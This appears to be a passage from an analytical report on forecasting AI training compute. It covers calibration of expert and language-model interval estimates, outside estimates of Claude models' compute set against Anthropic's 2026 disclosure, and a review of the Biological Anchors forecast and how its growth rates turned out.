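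SPIES produces intervals that contain the truth more often, even if it leaves the expert more attached to the best guess. Someone who needs an interval can reasonably use the calculated one and ignore how sure the expert feels afterwards. However, in Haran and colleagues' second experiment, the width of people's intervals varied with the layout of the bins. Two groups with bins of the same size gave almost identical widths, 33.4 and 33.5 degrees, although one saw a range twice as broad, so bin size probably mattered more than the range. The bin size chosen for a compute estimate may therefore affect how wide the interval is.

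Asking for probabilities across a range does not guarantee good calibration either. The economists in the Philadelphia survey have answered in this format for decades without being well calibrated.

*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* compares experts' estimates of risks to the natural environment in New Zealand bays before and after a workshop. It presents the wider intervals afterwards as evidence that meeting in a group can also reduce overconfidence.

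### Whether the experiments overstate overconfidence

Some philosophers argue that narrow intervals make sense as everyday guesses, where people balance being probably true against being informative, the trade-off that Linnemann and Azhar describe. Someone who expects about ten guests says "around ten", because "between 3 and 30" would be safer but wouldn't help anyone buy food. On this view, people asked for a 90% interval give a range that would be useful in conversation and pay little attention to the unfamiliar 90%.

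The argument explains several odd findings. In one experiment, the difference in width between people's 99% and 75% intervals was not statistically significant. In another, people who had just given ten 90% intervals said on average that about six of them were right, though they should have expected about nine if they were 90% sure of each. The argument also explains why asking for each bound separately works better. "Between 60 and 80 million" is more informative than "between 50 and 100 million", but if people are asked only for a number they are 95% sure is below the truth, 60 million is no more informative than 50 million.

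Hu and Simmons found that the width of people's 90% intervals had almost no correlation with their willingness to bet on their predictions, while their answers to direct questions about confidence did correlate with it. An interval may therefore be a poor guide to what its author believes.

But the defence is much weaker for a forecaster whom a government has explicitly asked for a 90% interval. McKenzie and colleagues gave participants a clear explanation, including how many misses to expect, and the participants' intervals still missed the truth more than half the time. Comparing the formats gives a rough measure of how much the defence can explain. When people gave a single range, their hit rate was 41 percentage points below the 80% target. Asking for the bounds separately, which in theory removed the reward for being informative, recovered 18 of those points and left a shortfall of 23.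 McKenzie and colleagues also note that people overestimate their own hit rate, with estimates consistently falling between their stated confidence and the true rate.

A better test would pay people for honest intervals. Paying only for hits would reward absurdly wide ranges. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the Winkler score. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the interval misses the truth, and a lower score is better. Moving the upper bound out by one unit adds 1 to the width but takes 20 off the penalty if the truth lies further out, so it improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is above 1 in 20. The same holds at the lower end, so the best strategy is to leave exactly 5% on each side, which is an honest 90% interval. If people paid in this way still gave intervals that were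 far too narrow, a preference for informative answers could not be the reason.

The strongest evidence that people can be well calibrated comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The forecasters gave probabilities for events such as Greece leaving the euro. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3%, and by 1% among those who were trained and worked in teams. About an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. It taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several opinions.

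Moore and colleagues chose the question formats, incentives and feedback they thought most likely to produce good calibration, so their result is close to a best case. Their forecasters never had to give a range for an unknown quantity, could update their forecasts as news came in, and learned how they had done. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* also links weather forecasters' good calibration to the feedback they get. Someone who estimates the compute behind a dangerous capability may wait years for the answer, or may never get it if no one builds the model or runs the right test.

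The tournament suggests that an adviser could get a better interval by asking for the probability that 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a given capability, then asking the same about 10²⁷, and building the interval from the answers. Training forecasters also takes little effort. But neither the training nor this way of asking replaces the feedback, so the 3% figure would be an optimistic assumption for compute forecasts.

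### Language models as estimators

Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval, a test of language models' Fermi estimates, from 1,000 school science competition questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Each answer is a power of ten, so the models give their intervals in orders of magnitude. The 99% intervals from small OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models contained the true answer about 65% of the time on average.

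Asking for a higher confidence level did not help. The middle column below gives the hit rates of the intervals that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini stated. For the last column, Epstein and colleagues calculated intervals from the probabilities that the model assigned to possible answers before it produced one.

| Stated confidence | Interval stated by the model | Interval from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
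| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model's probabilities reflected a good deal of uncertainty that its stated intervals left out. People also do better when asked for probabilities than for a range. Epstein and colleagues propose that a model uses only part of its own probability distribution when it states an interval. If that part holds 65% of the probability, even 99.8% intervals will contain only about 65% of the true answers. Different attempts would use different parts, so asking the same question many times and combining the outermost bounds should recover the full distribution. Repetition would not correct errors in the distribution itself.

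Their main remedy, conformal correction, needs no theory of why the intervals are too narrow. It measures the misses on questions with known answers and widens new intervals accordingly:

1. The model gives an interval from L to U for each of 500 calibration questions with a known answer y, all in powers of ten.
2. Each interval gets a score, the larger of L − y and y − U. If the interval is 10 to 12 and the answer is 15, the score is 3, the distance of the miss. If the answer is 11, the score is −1, because the answer lies inside with 1 to spare.
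3. The researcher sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position 0.99 × (500 + 1), rounded up, which is the 496th. Call it q.
4. Every new interval becomes L − q to U + q. If q were 4, an interval of 10 to 12 would become 6 to 16.

This works because, if a new question comes from the same pool as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than q, and so that the answer lies inside the widened interval, is therefore at least 496 in 501, or just over 99%.

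On 500 further questions, the corrected intervals had hit rates very close to the stated confidence. GPT-4o mini's Winkler score for 99% intervals fell from 238 to 109, so the improved coverage outweighed the extra width. But the method can widen intervals a lot, because at 99% the fifth-worst miss out of 500 determines how much it widens every interval, including those for easy questions.

FermiEval's hit rates come from small models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Newer models know more, but McKenzie and colleagues' experts also knew more than the novices and had nearly the same hit rate, so whether newer models have higher hit rates needs testing. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) designed a direct comparison in which people and language models give full distributions. A distribution counts as overconfident if it is narrower than the true one.

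A correspondent quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) thinks overconfidence is a psychological problem that no mathematical fix will solve consistently. Conformal correction is a mathematical fix that does work, but only when new questions resemble the ones it was learned from. A correction learned from questions like one about pennies in Pennsylvania is therefore not guaranteed to work for a question about the compute needed for a cyberattack that no model has carried out.

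A pool of past AI forecasts would be more suitable, but the method needs at least nine forecasts with known outcomes for a 90% interval, and at least 99 for a 99% interval. With exactly nine, it widens every new 90% interval by the worst miss among them. An adviser with too few forecasts has to use a correction from other fields and assume that people who forecast AI are about as overconfident as forecasters in those fields.

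## Estimating the compute of finished models: the Claude figures of December 2026

AI developers usually keep the training compute of their models secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. This should be the easiest of the AI estimates that matter for thresholds, because the training run is over and the developer knows the answer. If the developer publishes it, anyone can check the outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published part of the answer for the Claude models it had released that year.

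### Counting operations and counting chips

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database of AI models that this research group maintains, describes two main methods.

One method is to count the operations, for which C ≈ 6ND is a shortcut. The full count goes through the model layer by layer. Google researchers trained the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, in 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. Its layers perform about 310 million operations to process one token, and training on that token takes three times as many. The total is 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹, or about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸, about a third too high. Nearly all of the excess comes from 62 million parameters in look-up tables that turn words into numbers and need almost no arithmetic.

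Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used to process each token. For these models, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active, an outsider who uses the total will overestimate the compute eightfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

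Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the training compute was 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

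Epoch AI had to assume both the utilisation and the number format in that example. The format is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a wrong guess about the format can cause a larger error than a wrong guess about utilisation. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 but does not give the format or say whether the chip's faster circuits were used. Epoch AI thinks these omissions could change the estimate by a factor of four.

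Epoch AI prefers to count the operations when there is enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Outsiders often lack the inputs for either method when estimating the leading commercial models.

They can then work backwards from performance. Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models with known training compute, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would explain the scores of the model whose compute is unknown. This works only if that model's developer uses compute about as efficiently as the other developers do. If the developer needs a quarter of the usual compute to reach a given score, the method overestimates its training compute fourfold. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of leading language models from 2024, it limited this problem by using only comparison models at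 least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But outsiders can't measure the efficiency of a developer whose compute is secret.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives the estimates in its database one of three grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval.

| Grade | Interval, either way | Full width in orders of magnitude | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 1 | The developer reported the figure, or everything needed except utilisation |
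| Likely | factor of 10 | 2 | A further detail is ambiguous, such as MedBERT's number format |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 3 | Plausible ranges for unreported training time and hardware, as for OpenAI's GPT-4 |

An estimate can still get the top grade if utilisation is the only missing input, because utilisation typically falls between 0.3 and 0.5, a range of less than a factor of two. Each model gets a single grade for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain of the three.

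Grading is a sensible precaution for people whose own intervals tend to be too narrow, because the width depends on which inputs the estimator judges to be missing, not on how sure the estimator feels. But the factors of 3, 10 and 31 are stated bounds, not measured hit rates. Testing whether nine in ten true values fall inside them would require many later disclosures, which developers seldom make.

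### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that many took considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, made the same points on social media. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining. Leaving out reinforcement learning therefore can't explain why the figure is lower than public estimates.

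Anthropic gave no figure for any single model and did not say which models were below 10²⁶. The strongest may well be above it. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, notes that the wording allows for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic has three unreleased ones, including the most capable model it has built, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

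An upper limit also gives little information about the size of the errors. Suppose an outsider had estimated 2 × 10²⁶ for one of the models below the line. The estimate was off by a factor of about two if the model really took 9 × 10²⁵, which is good for an outsider, but by a factor of ten if it took 2 × 10²⁵.

Kaplan explains the low figures by saying that recent gains in capability have come more from better methods than from bigger training runs. If so, outsiders who infer a much bigger run from a much better model will guess too high. Figures from Kaplan's post, reported by 机器之心, illustrate this risk. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same error in predicting text after pretraining, 0.279, so pretraining had probably changed little between them. Yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then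 to 140.5. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, but someone working backwards from the scores could not tell how much of the rise came from extra compute and how much from better methods.

Scores can even put models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 (an error of 0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index (137 against 149).

### Nesov's estimate and its correction

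Nesov had used another method to estimate the compute of Claude Opus 4.x, a family of large Anthropic models, and revised the estimate after the disclosure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens (D) | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

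The new total is lower by a factor of 4.2, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, although no single input changed by more than a factor of two. The reason is that Nesov did not estimate the number of tokens separately. He assumed that Anthropic had divided its compute between model size and data in the most efficient way, which implies a certain number of tokens per active parameter. If that ratio is *r*, then D = rN, and the formula becomes:

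C ≈ 6 × N × rN = 6rN²

The estimate therefore depends on the square of the parameter count. Cutting the count from 650 to 450 billion, a factor of 1.44, lowers the estimate by a factor of 2.1. Halving *r* lowers it by another factor of two.

This is an extreme case of correlated errors. If the token count is a fixed multiple of the parameter count, any error in one is repeated in the other. If the parameter count is good to within a factor of two, the product of parameters and tokens is then good only to within a factor of four, even before counting any error in *r*. If the two counts had independent errors, each within a factor of two, the product would be good to within a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7.

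Nesov's parameter count was itself an inference from the price of using the model. A model with more active parameters needs more operations per token, so it costs more to run. An outsider who knows the price and assumes a profit margin can work out roughly what Anthropic spends on each token, and from that how large the model can be. The missing link is the utilisation of the chips that serve customers, which is a different figure from utilisation during training. Roughly:

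cost per token ∝ active parameters ÷ utilisation

For a fixed running cost, the inferred model size is proportional to the assumed utilisation, which Nesov had put at 0.6 to 0.7. If the chips achieve less than that, each token takes more chip time, so a model with the same running cost must be smaller. Overestimating how efficiently Anthropic serves its customers therefore made the model look too large. This in turn inflated the estimate of its training data, so the estimate of training compute contained both errors.

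After the disclosure, Nesov worked in the opposite direction, supposing that the true compute was about four times lower. At 120 tokens per parameter, the model would then be half as large, and it would fit the price and the assumed margin only if utilisation were about 0.3. Nesov instead spread the correction across both assumptions, setting utilisation at about 0.4 and the ratio at 60 tokens per parameter. Scaling the old figures in proportion to utilisation would give about 400 billion parameters, close to the 450 billion he settled on.

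Other combinations also fit. A model with 318 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter would have taken 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as would one with 650 billion active parameters and 29 tokens per parameter. The disclosure limits total compute, but we can't tell from it which factor was wrong. The total of 7.3 × 10²⁵ is also a guess, since Anthropic said only that most of its models were below 10²⁶, not that Opus 4.x was among them. Nesov thinks it likely that some Opus 4.x models were below that threshold. If so, his first estimate was at least three times too high, and the fourfold figure reflects his judgement of how far below 10²⁶ the true value lies.

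Nesov also changed his hardware assumptions. He had assumed that Anthropic trained the model with 8-bit numbers on the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He now guesses 16-bit numbers and the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. The chips run half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the two changes together cut the compute to a quarter over the same training time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation 25,000 of them would need about 12 weeks for 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original 50,000 chips, running at the 8-bit speed, would have needed about the same time for 3 × 10²⁶. Both training runs are plausible, so an outsider who checked one method against the other would have found nothing wrong with the first version.

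The mistake would not have been visible in Anthropic's spending either. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, running 25,000 H100s for 12 weeks would cost about $100 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending, and a run four times as expensive would be 4%. Much of a developer's compute goes to experiments, generating training data and serving customers, so the total is a poor guide to the compute used for any one model.

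### From finished models to future ones

An estimate like Nesov's first one would probably count as Speculative under Epoch AI's rules, because it relied on plausible values for things that Anthropic had not reported. Speculative is the widest grade, and its factor of 31 either way around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives an interval from about 10²⁵ to 10²⁸. That easily includes the revised figure of 7.3 × 10²⁵, as would a factor of 10, but a factor of 3 would reach down only to 10²⁶ and miss it. The Speculative interval covers the fourfold error, but it is too wide to show whether the model was above or below 10²⁶ FLOP, which a regulator using that threshold would want to know.

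Outside estimates can be very accurate when the developer publishes the details. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer method gives 210 million parameters for the original transformer, and its developers reported 213 million. The same arithmetic applies to Claude, but the inputs are secret, and a better formula would not make up for that.

The errors that Anthropic described were also mostly overestimates, which suggests that the intervals were centred too high. But Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), although McCandlish concedes that the company can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, estimates that are too high for Claude could be about right for other companies' models, and dividing every outside estimate by four would make some of them too low. One developer's disclosure is a good reason to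 extend intervals downwards, but a weaker reason to lower the centre of every developer's interval.

An error in estimating a finished model's compute also carries over into forecasts. Nesov had expected the first training run of a leading 2027 model to take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. After the disclosure, he lowered his guess for Anthropic's next large model to 1.5 × 10²⁷, again a fourfold cut. Even that could be more than a capable model needs. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ if research keeps becoming more productive.

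Estimates of the compute needed for a dangerous capability often start from an existing model that almost has it, and multiply that model's compute by the further increase required. Outsiders are uncertain about both numbers. One fourfold miss is too little evidence to set the width of an interval, but suppose the 90% interval is a factor of 4 either way for the starting figure and a factor of 10 either way for the further increase. These are 0.6 and 1 orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(0.6² + 1²), or about 1.17 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 15 either way.

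The two errors may well not be independent. An outsider who underestimates how efficiently a developer trains will overestimate the compute behind the existing model, and is likely to overestimate the further increase for the same reason. If the two errors always moved together, the interval would extend by a factor of 40 either way. The developer's own staff know how much compute the existing model took, so they face only the factor of 10 for the further increase.

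## Biological Anchors: a decomposed estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI

When no existing model comes close to a capability, an estimator needs another starting point. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, started from the computation that a human brain performs, or that evolution performed in producing one, and adjusted those figures to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI.

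AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In the Biological Anchors report, Cotra associates it with world economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%. This is a much higher bar than a dangerous capability, since a model could help someone plan a cyberattack without affecting growth. The report's figures therefore can't be used directly as a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities. But the report is one of the most ambitious Fermi estimates of training compute, and several of its factors can now be checked.

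### Six estimates of the requirement

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the model has two halves. One estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. The other estimates how much compute developers will be able to afford each year and how much more each unit of compute will achieve as methods improve. In the model, transformative AI becomes possible when developers can afford the required compute.

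Cotra used six hypotheses, or anchors, because no single way to estimate the compute requirement from biology was obvious, and gave each a probability. The median estimates are for 2020 training methods.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network, with examples lasting 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
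| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with examples lasting 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network, with examples lasting 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network, with examples lasting 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

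The three horizon anchors use the same formula:

C = F × H × n

Here F is the number of operations the model performs per second when thinking at human speed, H is the length of a training example in seconds, and n is the number of examples. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and allowed the model ten times as many. Based on existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8.

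H, the "effective horizon", was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. One word may be enough for a model learning to predict the next word, but a model learning to plan over several months may need months of experience. The middle value of H is 32 seconds for the short horizon, so a median of 10³¹ FLOP implies about 3 × 10¹³ examples. For the long horizon it is about a year, a million times longer, which accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between the two FLOP medians.

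An error in F is almost squared in the compute estimate, because F also determines the number of parameters and therefore the number of examples. If F is ten times too high, the estimate is about 10¹·⁸, or 60, times too high. A similar link between model size and data inflated Nesov's estimate for Claude.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ in total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, partly because AI models learn from far more experience than people do, though she chose the factor "somewhat arbitrarily". The language model GPT-3, for example, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She also reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, since the game-playing system AlphaStar had used that much, for about $1 million. She therefore ruled out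 anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted values up to 10²⁷, which moved the median to 10²⁸.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10⁴ operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time during the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

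The genome anchor gives the model only 750 million parameters. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes, which is easier than searching among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. If they could, a model that quickly learned new video games should have cost little more than $2 million to train, but nobody had built one.

The weights are judgements, and Cotra acknowledges that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. They happen to balance around the medium-horizon anchor, with a combined 35% on the three anchors with lower medians and 35% on the three rows below it in the table. The middle of the combined distribution therefore lies near the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which Cotra could have reached with that anchor alone. The other anchors mostly widen the distribution, since the lowest and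 highest medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart.

### From a requirement to a date

To turn the compute requirement into dates, Cotra projected that companies would spend more on each training run, each dollar would buy more computation, and better methods would reduce the compute needed. She assumed that these methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, but reduce it by at most two to five orders of magnitude by 2100. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the results in *Biological Anchors*. The median date for transformative AI was 2052, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031 and a nearly 80% chance by 2100.

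A simple calculation that ignores the limits on each trend comes close to the middle date. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude below 3 × 10³⁴. Cotra's three trends together raise effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.37 orders of magnitude. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 31 years, until 2051.

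### How the growth rates turned out

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) checks these growth rates against data that Epoch AI has since collected. It draws on *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 report card on a successor to Cotra's model. The rates below are yearly multiples, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. The last two columns show each difference compounded over five years and its share of the total, both on a log scale.

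| Factor | Cotra | Later data | Shortfall over five years (orders of magnitude) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 13% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Length of training runs | left out | 1.5 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Better methods | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 55% |
| All together | 2.4 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 100% |

Effective compute grew about 4.5 times as fast each year as Cotra expected, which adds up to a factor of about 1,900 over five years. (Alexander's text says that Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year, but that is the later figure for physical compute, 1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5. Cotra's own factors multiply to 2.4.)

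All four errors were in the same direction and added up to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Errors of these sizes with random signs would typically have added up to about 2.1. This doesn't prove that a cautious outlook caused all of them, since four independent errors would all be in the same direction one time in eight.

Leaving out the length of training runs was more reasonable than its 27% share suggests. Cotra was forecasting decades ahead, and run length can't grow by half every year for that long. After 30 years at that rate, a one-month run would have grown to about 16,000 years. Over the first five years, however, the omission understated training compute by almost a factor of eight.

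The error in estimating algorithmic progress came partly from the evidence and partly from how Cotra used it. Her main source, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, retrained image-recognition models from different years until they matched AlexNet, a 2012 model. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the requirement halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain per year. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, so it understated progress at the frontier.

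Cotra then assumed even slower progress, arguing that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition but not on transformative AI, because nobody had trained one. Lowering the yearly gain from 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold accounts for about 30% of the error in methods on a log scale, and the source's low figure accounts for the rest. Her limits on total improvement would also have failed quickly. For the medium horizon, she allowed three orders of magnitude by 2100, but a threefold gain each year would have reached that limit by 2026.

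### Whether one bad factor explains the miss

Alexander concludes that misjudging one parameter can ruin a project that gets almost everything else right, and that correcting methods alone would have brought the forecast very close. We can test this with the simple calculation from before by keeping the requirement at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and changing only the growth rates.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, yearly multiple | Year the requirement is reached |
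|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 | 2051 |
| Methods at 1.7, as Hernandez and Brown found | 3.1 | 2044 |
| Methods corrected to 3.0, the rest unchanged | 5.5 | 2036 |
| Everything except methods corrected | 4.6 | 2037 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7 | 2031 |

The estimate for methods had the largest single error, but correcting only the other three errors would have moved the date almost as far. The date in the last row still depends on training runs getting longer for another decade. Without that growth, the date is 2033.

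Crox's recalculation changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. The successor model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, put full automation of the economy at around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* brings this forward to late 2034 with the new growth rates alone. Crox then lowered the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and the two changes together gave a date of around 2030. Crox based the lower requirement on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that going from 1% to 100% would take six further orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox admits that the share of tasks is hard to ground in data. Alexander presents 2030 as the model's result with Epoch AI's numbers, but about half of the change came from lowering the requirement, which is more debatable than updating the growth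 rates.

### The dispute over the method

When no single estimate was convincing, Cotra made several reasonable ones and weighted them by how plausible they seemed. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defends the method as useful for setting bounds on when transformative AI might arrive.

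The bounds have held up less well at the early end. Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and according to Alexander, the report gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. If transformative AI arrives that soon, it will fall outside the middle 80% of Cotra's distribution. One miss wouldn't show that the distribution was badly calibrated, but the early end matters most to a government deciding how soon to prepare.

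Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the method. He argued that if people don't understand how transformative AI will work, their estimates of the factors will have no connection to reality. Averaging the estimates doesn't help, because errors cancel only if the estimates contain some information about the answer. For example, it is far from clear that the computation in nematodes' nervous systems has anything to do with the compute needed to train an AI. Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and he expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did.

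Alexander replies that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. That is true, but they cancel because Cotra's weights, which are her own judgement, are balanced around the medium horizon. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore has some merit, since the centre of the estimate was close to a direct guess that the medium horizon was right, and the other anchors did little to check it.

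Yudkowsky's predicted change of approach is harder to judge. Alexander thinks that no such shift had happened by early 2026 and that AI progress had remained smooth and measurable in effective compute. The main exception he discusses is extra computation while a model works on an answer, which became important around 2024, but he considers it too small to explain the miss. That seems fair for estimating dates on a scale of a dozen orders of magnitude, but the exception matters more for a compute threshold, because a larger token budget can improve a model's results without more training, as it did in AISI's hacking tests.

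Alexander still accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would have plenty of time to find better ones, so AI would probably arrive earlier, through either existing methods or new ones. Existing methods improved quickly, so Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date has held up better than Cotra's so far, although the new approach he described has not appeared.

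David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, raised a different objection. His main criticism, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach. Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and spread the probability among them. The same page describes how Bayesian reasoning instead combines two bell-curve estimates of one quantity into a single curve, whose mean is weighted toward the more precise estimate.

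The choice greatly affects the width. Suppose one estimate is centred on 10³¹ and another on 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The Bayesian combination is centred on 10³⁴·⁵ with a standard deviation of only 1.4 orders of magnitude. It is narrower than either estimate and puts most of its probability in a range where each estimate put little. Spreading the probability keeps both peaks and the wide gap between them. When two estimates disagree this much, at least one of them probably comes from a faulty model, so the wider result is safer to report.

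Some critics suspect that the desire for a respectable answer influenced the choice of inputs. They argue that Cotra might not have consciously aimed for the 2050s, but that if one input had implied a much earlier date, she might have adjusted others until the result looked sensible. The inputs certainly left room for this, since one forecaster who replaced them with personal best guesses at the time remembers getting a median of around 2030.

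The evidence on methods only partly supports this suspicion. Cotra knew of just one other paper that tried to measure progress in methods systematically, and it mostly predated modern AI, so she had little choice of source. She did assume slower progress than her source found, which delayed the date in the simple calculation by seven years. But she explained why, and warned that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction. Using the source's figure unchanged would still have given 2044. We can't tell her motive from the numbers, since the same choice could come from honest caution or from a wish to avoid a startling result.

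### What splitting the estimate made possible

One defence of the report is that decomposition at least showed which factor failed. Alexander could replace Cotra's 1.3 with 3 and see that this factor accounted for most of the error, which critics could not have done with a direct guess of "around 2050". Readers could also question that factor before the results came in. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on progress in methods than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this warning and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

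But the list of spending, prices and methods did not show that run length was missing, and a later analyst had to add it. Being open about the weakest factor did not widen the interval either. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who wrote that the model was probably overconfident because it treated the price trend and progress in methods as single values instead of distributions. Cotra gave the compute requirement a range of many orders of magnitude but gave no interval for a growth rate taken largely from one paper.

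That mattered because errors in growth rates accumulate. If the compute requirement is set ten times too high, it stays ten times too high, which at Cotra's growth rates delays the forecast date by less than three years. But if methods improve 3-fold a year and the forecast assumes 1.3-fold, it is off by 0.36 orders of magnitude after one year, 3.6 after ten and about 11 after thirty. The thirty-year error is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3 and the central requirement. Cotra could have addressed this by giving each growth rate a range, with the widest for the factor she had studied least.

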